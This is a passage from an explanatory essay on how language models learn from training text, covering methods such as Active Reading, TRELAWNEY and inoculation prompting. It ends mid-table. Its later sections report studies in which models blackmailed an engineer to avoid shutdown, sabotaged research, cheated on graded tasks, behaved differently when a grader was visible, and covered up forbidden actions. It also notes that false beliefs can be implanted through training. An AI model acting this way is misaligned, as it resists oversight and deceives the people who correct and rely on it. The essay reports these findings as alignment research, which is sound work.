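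Retrieval puts the training sentence back in the prompt, where the model can more easily answer the hard question in the Plato table. What the weights retain from a sentence depends on the cue that came with it in training. A stored copy keeps the whole sentence, so nobody has to decide in advance what it will be useful for. Neither retrieving irrelevant documents nor training on larger batches brought a similar improvement on the reversals, so the benefit did not come simply from processing more text.

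But a network can use a retrieved document only if it has learned how to use its context. In the successful reversal experiment, one training example in eight stated a fact and its reverse together, which gave the network practice in deriving one from the other. Without these examples, the network got only about 12 percent of the held-out reversals right, even with perfect retrieval. On the codes, its accuracy was about 6 percent after a similar change. The agent that learned from reward also needed practice, which it got by pursuing several goals in a row in the same maze.

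Next-token prediction helps to explain why large language models handle prompts so well. In ordinary documents, later passages often restate, apply or draw conclusions from earlier ones. A network that can use the earlier text in many ways predicts the later text better, so next-token prediction trains this skill directly. It puts much less pressure on the network to store a fact in a form that will be useful in an unrelated document later.

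Finding the right memory is a separate problem, which the oracle avoids. A search for "Aristotle" would easily find the sentence about Plato. But the student who asks why her infection came back needs a passage about resistant bacteria, which may share no important words with her question.

### Searching the weights by thinking

A model may also be able to retrieve facts from its weights by writing them down before it answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) first taught Gemini 2.5 Flash about invented categories. They showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The model learned to recall relevant facts in its chain of thought, which put them in its context.

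On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It also succeeded on a second set of facts that it had not practiced reasoning about. Adding inferences to the training data for the first set did not help with the second, presumably because this gave the model particular conclusions rather than a way to reach new ones.

Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through many of the people it had learned about, recalled what each was known for and rejected those who didn't fit, such as an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist. This is a rough version of the sum in Bayes' rule, done one name at a time. It succeeds only if the model comes up with the right name and recalls that person's description correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues found that this search worked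 far better than answering directly but still much worse than having the facts in the prompt.

### Learning things for no particular purpose

Making a network more goal-directed would not by itself give it latent learning. Tolman's theory is known as purposive behaviorism because he saw behaviour as directed at goals (Ormrod, 2008), but the rats in these experiments learned where the food was before they had any use for it. People also learn things before they need them. Readers who had imagined themselves as burglars recalled more about a leaking roof once they thought like home buyers.

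If anything, the networks' learning was too closely tied to the task at hand. A learner who cared about only one question could have the same problem. The student with the biology chapter may skip the pages on cell walls because they don't explain her infection, and then lack the knowledge she needs when she later wonders how penicillin works.

Researchers don't fully understand how animals keep such information. Lampinen and colleagues cite one study in which rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for episodic memory, showed no latent learning, and another in which rats with similar damage still showed it. Episodic memory may therefore be only one of several ways animals keep this information.

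A purpose still helps when a learner searches for what it knows, as hunger helped the rats. A learner can also prepare by asking other questions while reading, and methods such as Active Reading and New News have a model do roughly this with its training text. But this covers only the questions that somebody thinks of in advance, whereas a rat that has wandered through the whole maze can find the water as well as the food.

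## Can a model be trained to study a text instead of only predicting it?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he treats a book as "a set of prompts" rather than as text to train on. The prompts lead him to generate material of his own or to discuss the book with friends at a book club, and he said people gain knowledge by manipulating information in this way. He saw no equivalent in the training of language models, and wanted pretraining to include a stage in which a model thinks a text through and tries to reconcile it with what it already knows.

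Models handle a text most flexibly when it is in their prompt, so one way to build such a stage is to have a model write about a text in its prompt, then finetune a model on the results. Researchers were already doing this when Karpathy spoke. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) compares its method, EntiGraph, to a student writing diverse notes on a textbook. A model first lists the people, places and concepts in a text, then writes about how each pair and each group of three are related. Twenty concepts give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. EntiGraph turned 265 articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens in total, into 455 million tokens of notes.

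Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, was trained on the notes and then answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the original texts. Its accuracy rose from about 39 to 56 percent, which was 80 percent of the improvement it got when it could consult the texts. GPT-4 scored 51 percent on these questions from memory and 86 percent with the texts, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). But GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model than Llama, had written the notes, so Llama was learning from another model's study of the texts.

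### How Active Reading works

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had the model write its own study material and also choose how to study. Their method has three steps:

1. The model sees a document and a request for strategies, specific to that document, that would help someone learn and remember everything in it. It might suggest a timeline for a chapter of history, or an analogy for a difficult concept.
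2. A new prompt contains the document and one of the strategies, and the model applies it. This happens separately for each strategy and produces many different texts about the same document.
3. The researchers finetune the model on these texts with the ordinary next-token loss, mixing in some pretraining text so that it doesn't lose other abilities.

For the chapter on antibiotics, one strategy might be to explain to a patient why an infection came back, and another to make a table of the ways bacteria resist each drug. The model studies the chapter in the second step, and in the third it only learns to predict what it wrote.

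In a second version of the method, the prompt gives the model a purpose for reading the document, such as preparing for a trivia competition. It instructs the model to write questions covering every piece of information in the document and then, for each question, a strategy for memorising that kind of information.

Lin and colleagues tested both versions with Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial disclosures, some of which require calculation or reasoning as well as finding information. Each method generated about four billion words of text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The model answered from memory except in the last two rows.

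| Training | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, no stated task | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, told the task | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
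| None, documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |
| None, larger model with documents in the prompt | 90.6 | 92.5 | 57.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the model trained with Active Reading did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right article. This comparison makes Active Reading look slightly better than it is, because the untrained model wasn't good at using the article, as the larger model's score shows. On FinanceBench, the same small model did much better when given the documents than when answering from memory after studying them.

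Lin and colleagues checked 100 of the Wikipedia questions and found that the synthetic questions and answers covered the most facts, even though they taught the model less than Active Reading did. They think Active Reading worked better because its texts were more varied. Its texts about the same document shared fewer sequences of words.

The synthetic questions may also have been a weak baseline, because the prompt asked for the shortest possible answers. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the model explain each answer. On the articles and books that EntiGraph used, an 8B model then learned more per token from its own questions and answers than from its own Active Reading texts. Without the explanations, accuracy was poor. People also benefit from explaining a text to themselves, so it is plausible that the thinking in each example matters as well as the variety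 of examples.

### A stated purpose and the choice of strategy

Nearly all of the improvement came without a stated purpose. On the Wikipedia questions, replacing repeated articles with Active Reading raised accuracy by 47 points, and mentioning the trivia competition added only three more. On FinanceBench, naming the task lowered accuracy on finding information by almost five points. In the surprise memory tests, too, what people did with the words mattered far more than whether they expected a test.

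The comparison doesn't isolate purpose. The prompt that names the task also asks the model to list questions before choosing strategies, so the extra three points could come from that step. Lin and colleagues don't explain why naming the task hurt performance on FinanceBench. A model that guesses what a financial analyst will need may neglect other details, as the student neglected the pages on cell walls. Some of the difference may also be chance. The purpose also affects only what the model writes. When the weights change, the loss counts every token equally, as in pretraining.

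Purpose might matter more in choosing how to study. A deliberate learner picks a method that suits the material, and Active Reading leaves that choice to the model. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether letting the model choose helps by replacing its strategies with seven prompts, based on research into human learning and used for every document. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, questions that require critical thinking, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

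The fixed prompts did at least as well as Active Reading. After studying 200 Wikipedia passages, a model with seven billion weights answered 91.3 percent of questions about them from memory with the fixed prompts and 90.3 percent with Active Reading. On the articles and books, the fixed prompts scored 57.0 percent and Active Reading 51.8 percent. To find out why, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the text from each strategy for five of these documents. The models could apply a good strategy but didn't reliably come up with one. Many of the strategies that Active Reading had produced barely improved the model or even made it worse.

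The best strategy seems to depend on the material. With less training text, two of the seven prompts, for implications and critical questions, did better than the full set on the Wikipedia passages (88.2 against 87.7 percent) but worse on the articles and books (51.5 against 52.3 percent). These differences are small. If they are real, a learner that could tell which method suits which text would have an advantage, but Active Reading did not achieve this in these tests.

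### Studying all of Wikipedia

The Wikipedia questions in the table came from only about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia's articles. When Lin and colleagues had the model study 4 and then 16 times as many articles, its accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They fixed this with two changes.

One change was to raise the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each gradient step, from 0.00001 to 0.0003. The researchers suspected that the smaller steps kept the network too close to its old weights to store so many facts. But the larger steps damaged abilities the model already had, so they also added ordinary pretraining text until it matched the amount of study material on the wider Wikipedia.

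The researchers kept the amount of training on the original articles fixed and added more of everything else, until the original articles made up only 2.5 percent of the total. The model recovered its other abilities and, surprisingly, its accuracy on the original questions. The models that did badly along the way still gave plausible wrong answers. One of them, asked who won a certain award in 2010, named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. So these models could still answer questions but were confusing related facts. Lin and colleagues don't know why ordinary text helped.

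For the final version, the model generated a trillion tokens about six million articles, roughly 170,000 per article. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on this text and an equal amount of pretraining text, making four passes through both. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, the larger collection that the Wikipedia questions came from. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.3 percent, and a Llama model with 405 billion weights answered 17.1 percent.

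The gains were smaller on two sets of more ordinary questions, at two and four points. WikiExpert's score fell from 54.4 to 48.6 percent on mathematical word problems and from 48.0 to 39.4 percent on short programming tasks.

In *EVE*, Atrio, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran into the same tradeoff when they used Active Reading to help train a model on Earth science. Learning rates high enough to teach the model facts made it worse at following instructions. They chose an intermediate rate, used more general text than Earth science text, and averaged the weights from ten training runs. The finished model did better than the starting model on Earth science questions and kept its general abilities. Active Reading supplied only part of the training text, so this result doesn't show how much it contributed.

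### New News

Remembering who won an award is a limited test of learning, because the student also needs to work out what a new fact implies. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 invented but plausible news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and world events, with five multiple-choice questions for each. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as

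$$(x+y)\cdot y,$$

and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. In another item, an astrophysicist discovers a Morse code signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation, and a question asks whether we are alone in the universe.

The researchers used Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights. The models with at least three billion usually answered well with the news in their prompt but poorly after ordinary finetuning on it. Park and colleagues then had each model write its own training data in one of three ways, always with the news in the prompt:

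- *Paraphrases.* The model restates the news ten times in a row, with a request to change the style each time.
- *Implications.* It writes paragraphs about what the news would lead to.
- *Questions and answers.* It writes questions about the news in one conversation and answers them in another, reasoning as if it had already known the news. The training data then contains the questions and answers without the news itself.

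In a model with 14 billion weights, paraphrases helped little, while implications and questions helped a lot. Questions worked best overall, and in mathematics and programming they brought the larger models close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. A gap remained for discoveries, records and events. A formula may be easier to practise because it can be turned into endless exercises with definite answers. What follows from a discovery such as a signal from space depends on many other beliefs, and even the thousand or so questions and answers that the model studied for each news item may leave out most of them.

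Park and colleagues also tried putting the news at the start of each training example, before the question and answer. The models then learned almost nothing, because the news had already made the answer easy to predict. The gradient at the output is the prediction minus the outcome, $p - o$. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 without the news and 0.99 with it, the gradient for that answer shrinks from −0.9 to −0.01 when the news is included.

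They call this contextual shadowing, and it complicates Karpathy's proposal. If a model writes out its thoughts about a chapter and then trains on both together, the chapter may make the thoughts too predictable to teach it much. To avoid this, the model needs to see the chapter while writing its thoughts, then train on them without it. Ordinary textbooks could cause the same problem, since they define a term and then use it for the rest of the chapter.

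In most training runs, as a model got better at answering questions about the news from memory, it became worse at answering them with the news in its prompt. Training for longer often reversed this decline. Park and colleagues could not identify the cause.

### Does self-written text run out of variety?

Karpathy had a reason to doubt that any of this could achieve much. He told Patel that a model's thoughts about a book may look excellent but are "silently collapsed", meaning that a model that reflects on the same chapter ten times will write much the same thing each time. Similarly, ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. He said that a model gets worse if it keeps training on such text.

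The first part of this argument can be put into numbers. If a model has $K$ equally likely things to say about a chapter, then $n$ samples contain on average

$$K\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

different ones. With three things to say, ten samples already contain 2.95 of them, and a thousand more would add almost nothing. With a thousand things to say, nearly all of the first ten samples are different, and the model can go on for a long time before it mostly repeats itself.

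Lin and colleagues' results fit this well. Paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to restate a document. The gains from synthetic questions also levelled off, but Active Reading was still helping at four billion words. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the model that studied with the seven prompts kept improving until it had 4,000 times as much text as the original passages. By then it was almost as accurate from memory as it had been with the passages in its prompt (91.3 against 91.4 percent). It had written all of that text itself, so a model can keep learning from its own text for much longer than Karpathy's example suggests.

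But in both experiments, the model wrote all its notes before training on any of them, and always with the original document available. Neither experiment tested Karpathy's warning that a model gets worse when it trains on its own output again and again.

Han and colleagues found a limit even without repeated rounds. On the articles and books, Active Reading and three other methods all levelled off within 700 million tokens, below the accuracy of a model that could look up relevant passages. The Active Reading texts varied in style but kept returning to the same topics, because the prompt let the model choose what to write about. The researchers then told the model to focus on a different question for each text. When they combined these texts with questions and answers, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time they doubled the training text. Llama reached 68.2 percent, compared with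 65.3 percent when it looked up passages. In five of six comparisons across three sets of questions, the trained models were more accurate than models that looked up passages.

A larger model wrote those documents, so this was not pure self-study. Still, the result suggests that purposes can be useful in a way that a single stated task doesn't reveal. One overall purpose can narrow what a model writes about, but many specific questions make it cover parts of the text that it would otherwise pass over. The texts that Lin and colleagues generated from imagined questions were also more varied than those generated without a stated task.

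When models have no document to write about, the results are closer to what Karpathy describes. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), researchers had models write text without any prompt and then trained them on it. One small model temporarily improved at mathematics, programming and structured reasoning, but the effect depended on the model. The small model's text was concentrated on material to which it already assigned high probability.

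*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained over several rounds on their own exercises will, without intervention, write too many for skills they already have. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, varied the wording but didn't reliably make the exercises more useful. Karpathy had also doubted that more randomness would be enough, since a model might start using very rare words or drift into a language of its own. Targeting the model's failures and encouraging less likely tokens in a different way together produced more useful exercises.

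Models can even learn entirely from synthetic text if something other than the model writing it keeps it varied. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at PleIAs and several universities generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some other documents. They first gave one large model a rotating set of instructions, but its questions collapsed into a narrow range. So they trained a smaller model to write questions with features that a program chose at random, such as difficulty, language, style and the kind of person asking. A model with 600 million weights, trained only on the resulting text, scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents from the web. However, larger models had supplied much of the skill behind the text, so this doesn't show that a model can improve indefinitely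 by training on its own output.

The usefulness of a text depends on more than variety. Tang and colleagues measured repetition by compressing the texts about a document, since repetitive text compresses more. The table compares this measure with what the model learned from the 200 Wikipedia passages.

| Study material | Compression (higher means more repetitive) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
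| Paraphrases | 5.1 | 86.9 |
| Questions and answers | 9.0 | 89.6 |
| Active Reading | 4.2 | 90.3 |
| Seven fixed prompts | 4.4 | 91.3 |

The model learned more from the questions and answers than from the paraphrases, even though the questions and answers were more repetitive. But extreme repetition seems to be harmful. Text from SEAL, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write study material, scored 19.2 for repetition, and accuracy stalled at 74.2 percent.

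Karpathy was right that models tend to produce similar outputs when left to themselves. Lists of concepts, specific questions, randomly chosen features and prompts from educational research can make up for much of this, but people designed nearly all of these, even where a model filled in the details. Karpathy also wanted models to reconcile a text with what they already know, which researchers have studied less. An Active Reading strategy may suggest linking a chapter to familiar facts, but the method doesn't require the model to check whether the two agree. Tang and colleagues told their model to stick strictly to the text, which stops it from inventing facts but also from disputing the text's claims.

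This kind of studying therefore works on falsehoods too. Slocum and colleagues used much the same method to implant false claims, such as the one about baking temperatures. A model could raise objections while it writes its notes, when it has the text in its prompt and can compare it with what it knows. The training text would then include those objections along with the claims they dispute.

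## Can goals and reasons be written into the training data?

People usually know where a text is going before they choose the words. A tenant writing to her landlord about a leaking roof knows the letter will end with a request for repairs, and she picks details that lead up to it. A language model in training predicts each word from only the words before it, so it has to predict those details before it reaches the request that explains them. Researchers have tried adding this kind of missing information to the training text, such as where a passage is heading, where it came from, or why someone behaves as they do.

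### Telling a model where the text is going

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copy a later part of a training text and insert it earlier as a goal, a method they call TRELAWNEY. For example, a story might read "Mia found a kite. The string was broken. She asked her grandfather for help. They flew the kite together." After the first sentence, their program could insert "I want the third sentence from here to be: They flew the kite together." Special markers show where the goal begins and ends, and the rest of the story follows unchanged.

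The network's architecture stays the same, and so does nearly everything about the loss. If $a$ is the opening, $z$ the inserted goal and $b$ the rest of the text, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(z \mid a) - \log p(b \mid a, z).$$

The first term trains the model to propose a plausible goal, and the second trains it to write text that works towards one. The loss leaves out the marker that opens a goal, because its position is arbitrary and the model would otherwise learn to interrupt its writing at random. Half of the training examples contain no inserted goal.

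A route-finding puzzle shows what ordinary training can miss. Several paths leave a starting point, but only one reaches the destination, and after the first step there is only one way to continue. During training, the model is given the correct first step when it predicts the second, so it only has to continue along that path. It can get almost every step right without learning to find the path that reaches the destination. When it has to produce a whole route, it guesses the first step. With 2, 5 and 20 paths of length five, a Llama model with a billion weights found the right route 50, 20 and 5 percent of the time, exactly the rates expected from guessing.

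TRELAWNEY puts some points from the middle of the route before the first step, so the model can't reach them by following arrows from the start. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the program chose the inserted part at random. The task in the last column is to work step by step through an algorithm that finds groups of points in a network where one can get from any point to any other.

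| Training and use | 20 paths, length 5 | 2 paths, length 10 | Groups among 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 | 50 | 27 |
| TRELAWNEY, no goal in the text | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| TRELAWNEY, model writes its own goal | 100 | 91 | 51 |
| TRELAWNEY, user supplies a correct goal | 100 | 91 | 54 |

The model performed perfectly on the short routes even with no goal in the text, so it had learned to look ahead. On the long routes, it still guessed unless the text included a goal, which it could write itself. A model with three billion weights didn't need the goal. Choosing goals more carefully didn't always improve accuracy. When the program always inserted the first change in the algorithm's working as the goal, accuracy was only 31 percent on the groups without a goal.

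Thankaraj and colleagues also used TRELAWNEY to train a model on 300,000 simple children's stories, and had GPT-4 compare its stories with those of an ordinarily trained model. When the researchers stated a goal, GPT-4 chose the TRELAWNEY model's stories 76.5 percent of the time, even though the ordinary model's prompt included examples. Without a stated goal, it chose them only 40.4 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this lower figure to the stories' endings and see no loss of coherence or creativity, but the margin is too large to be chance, so the training seems to have made stories written without a stated goal worse.

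A model that writes towards a chosen ending has a task goal, at least while the goal is in its context. But that goal is about what the text should say, not what the model should know. A program copied the goal from the same text, and the model didn't help decide that the text was worth learning from.

### Labelling where a text comes from

A human reader usually knows whether she is reading a textbook or a forum, but pretraining normally removes this information. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of labelling training documents to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for their source. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead put a quality score at the front, taken from a reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like a text. A user could then ask for better text by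 starting the prompt with a high score.

To see what a label changes, suppose that half of the pages containing the words "Antibiotics can cure" come from a forum and half from textbooks. On the forum, the next word is "colds" 60 percent of the time, and in the textbooks 2 percent. A model that cannot tell the sources apart does best by averaging over them:

$$p(\text{colds}) = 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.31.$$

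If a label identifies each document's source, the network can learn separate probabilities for "colds" on forums and in textbooks. When "colds" appears on a forum page, the gradient for that word is −0.40 instead of −0.69, and the network can make the word more likely on forums without making it more likely in textbooks. The label should matter most near the beginning of a document, before the network can infer the source from the style.

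Gao and colleagues put the web address of each document's site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. They trained the model to predict the text but not the address. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 percent for ordinary training. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The one-point gain is small and comes from a single run of each kind, but similar gains appeared in models of four sizes and with three collections of text.

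The meaning of the addresses doesn't seem to help the model. When the researchers replaced every address with a random string, the average was again 56.7 percent. Labels that only grouped documents by endings such as "org" helped less. So the addresses help by marking which documents belong together, and the model has to learn what those documents have in common, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' network learned which random tags to rely on. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources, or may organise its knowledge better without distinguishing sources by quality.

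The model can also come to depend on the labels. One that saw them throughout training scored only 50.3 percent when tested without them, well below the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the labels out for the last tenth of training. Even then, putting the address of a trivia site in the prompt raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 54.7 to 60.9 percent, while the address of 4chan, a site known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6 percent.

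### Asking for a behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it

This dependence on context is sometimes useful, because finetuning a model on one narrow behaviour can change it far more broadly. Models trained to write insecure code also became more likely to express hostility to humanity, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker when the training conversations gave an educational context for the insecure code, so the reason given seems to have changed what the models learned.

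In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation and a method based on it. Before finetuning, they edit the training examples to include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In one experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions, with half of the answers in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other kinds of questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. They then repeated the training, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. When tested without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish and reliably used French. Putting an instruction about French before the French examples had the opposite effect.

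Contextual shadowing, which kept Park and colleagues' models from learning the news, helps explain this. When the instruction comes first, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training on it hardly changes the weights.

The prompt doesn't have to give a reason. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three training sets, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. But the effect depends on what the prompt leads the model to expect. When the training data was insecure code, a prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors didn't help, and neither did a meaningless string. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model to speak Spanish whenever its instructions said "You are Bob." Afterwards, that sentence worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters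 worked less well.

In the online discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of another team that studied the method no longer thinks the original theory explains the results. That theory was that the instruction acts as an excuse, so the model learns "I did this because someone asked" and remains obedient.

Part of the effect may not depend on what the instruction means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that an arbitrary prompt can also keep a behaviour from spreading, if it stays the same throughout training. The model learns to show the behaviour only when the prompt is present. This can suppress wanted behaviour too, which may explain a result that puzzled Tan and colleagues. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish, and their instruction about Spanish also made it learn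 the capitals less well. Riché and Warncke could not say how much of the benefit comes from this conditioning, because the amount varies strongly with the setup. Rewording the prompt from example to example sometimes restored the wanted behaviour, but often brought back the unwanted one.

Inoculation suppresses a behavior without erasing it. Tan and colleagues could still elicit misaligned answers fairly easily with prompts that mentioned writing code but asked for nothing malicious.

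### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has tried to put reasons into the training text more directly. In its tests of fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text to see which would reduce these behaviors.

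| Training text | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour on the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | about 30 | 15 |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1 |
| An AI advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

In every training example behind the second row, the AI declined to misbehave in a situation very similar to the tests, but this training helped only a little. For the next row, the researchers had the model write its answers under an instruction to consider its ethical position carefully, then deleted the instruction before training. The AI took the same actions in these answers but gave more of its reasons for them.

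Training on the advice worked about as well with a fraction of the text, although the AI in it only talks about a user's dilemma, which is much less like the tests, where the AI uses tools and faces a dilemma itself. The model trained on the advice also did better than the others on a broader set of automated checks. The post's opening summary gives this model's rate of misbehaviour as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1 percent.

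Better reasons may not explain all of the drop in misbehaviour. To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no training, so the topic of ethical advice had little effect by itself. But rewriting improves an answer in many ways, and the researchers did not separate the effect of better reasons from that of better advice.

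Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories narrated a character's thoughts as well as its actions, and none focused on blackmail. After training on a large set of both, the models' rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, and in similar experiments the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

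A study by Chloe Li and colleagues isolates the effect of a reason much better. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports that they first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained certain tastes, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One copy's documents explained the tastes by pro-American values, and the other's by a concern for affordability. Both copies were then finetuned on identical statements of those tastes. The first copy came to lean towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. The documents had to explain the behaviour as a result of the value, because including both in the same training data was not enough. When the team used the method on Qwen3-32B, misbehaviour in shutdown dilemmas fell from 54 to 7 percent, though they have not tested whether this survives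 reinforcement learning.

Despite these results, Lindsey (2026), writing from within Anthropic, said in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used Kutasov and colleagues' methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

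The two accounts are compatible, since the weak result in the table's second row is a case of poor generalization. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training text generalized better than other text on a few tests, mostly with older and smaller models, and they warned that their tests could miss other kinds of misbehaviour. Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range of situations, so it is the better guide to how well these methods work so far.

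Training can also have broad effects without written reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a study in which OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone also reduced deception on other topics. Nobody has compared this method directly with Anthropic's.

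### A goal or a habit

A model could respond to goals and reasons in its training text in two ways. It might come to hold the goal, which here means that it works towards the result in new situations and by new means, even when the prompt doesn't mention the goal. Or it might only learn to continue one way after text that looks like a goal and another way after other text. Both lead to the same behaviour when the prompt contains such text, so the simplest way to tell them apart is to remove it.

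The evidence from this test is mixed. Without a stated goal, TRELAWNEY's improvement persisted on short routes but not on long ones. The model that had always seen web addresses scored lower when they were missing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. When the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to help with requests like that. Neither a general goal of causing harm nor a general commitment to avoiding it should depend on a grader.

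Another test is to change who the model is supposed to be. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in it had a different name. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. So part of what they learned from the training text was a description of a character called Claude, which they did not fully apply to themselves.

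The cheese experiment is harder to explain as a simple habit, because the reason affected opinions about art and policy that the finetuning never mentioned. But the model may have inferred what sort of person likes affordable cheese and then written as that person would. One could test whether it pursues affordability by telling it that cream cheese has become expensive and Brie cheap. If it likes cream cheese because it is affordable, it should switch to Brie rather than keep choosing cream cheese out of habit. The same approach would work with TRELAWNEY. If a new sentence in the kite story says that Mia's grandfather is away, a model with a task goal should find another way to get the kite into the air.

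Passing these tests would show only that a model has a task goal or a value. To test whether a goal affects learning, researchers could put the student's question, why an infection comes back after antibiotics, before the biology chapter during training and leave it out when testing what the model remembers. Readers who imagined being burglars were more likely to learn the details that mattered to a burglar, so a model that used the question in the same way should remember more about resistance than about cell walls. The training loss doesn't directly encourage this, because it counts both parts equally. In Active Reading, naming a task changed what the model wrote about a text, but in this test the text would stay the same. If the model only learned to condition on the question, it would remember the pages on resistance better only when the question appeared again.

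## What changes when training rewards useful thinking or success?

A student who gets stuck on a sentence can stop and work out where it is leading, but a network in ordinary pretraining must predict the next token without writing anything down first. Since 2024, researchers have tried letting models write a thought before each prediction and rewarding the thoughts that improve it. They have also trained models with rewards for results other than prediction, such as solving a problem or getting a message across.

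In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) had a model with seven billion weights write short thoughts after every token of ordinary web text. Training encouraged a thought if it made the next few tokens more probable than the model's average thought at that point did. Without practice on the test questions, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on school mathematics problems and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on common-sense questions. Thinking first can help a real model by breaking a hard prediction into easier steps, though it would not help a perfect predictor of text.

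### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward in a method called Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next and makes one prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches what follows in the text, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers started with a model of 14 billion weights that could already reason step by step, and trained it on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Many tokens in such text are easy to predict, so they used a smaller model to find the hard ones. The large model tried eight times to predict each of these, and reinforcement learning made the successful attempts more likely. The main training run lasted 1,000 steps.

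In one example, a text about vectors had reached the words "we can go over some". The model listed "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words, and wrote that teaching materials often follow a formula with steps or examples. This is a modest case of relating a text to prior knowledge.

The table gives the percentage of tokens that the model predicted correctly in new mathematical text.

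| Model | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
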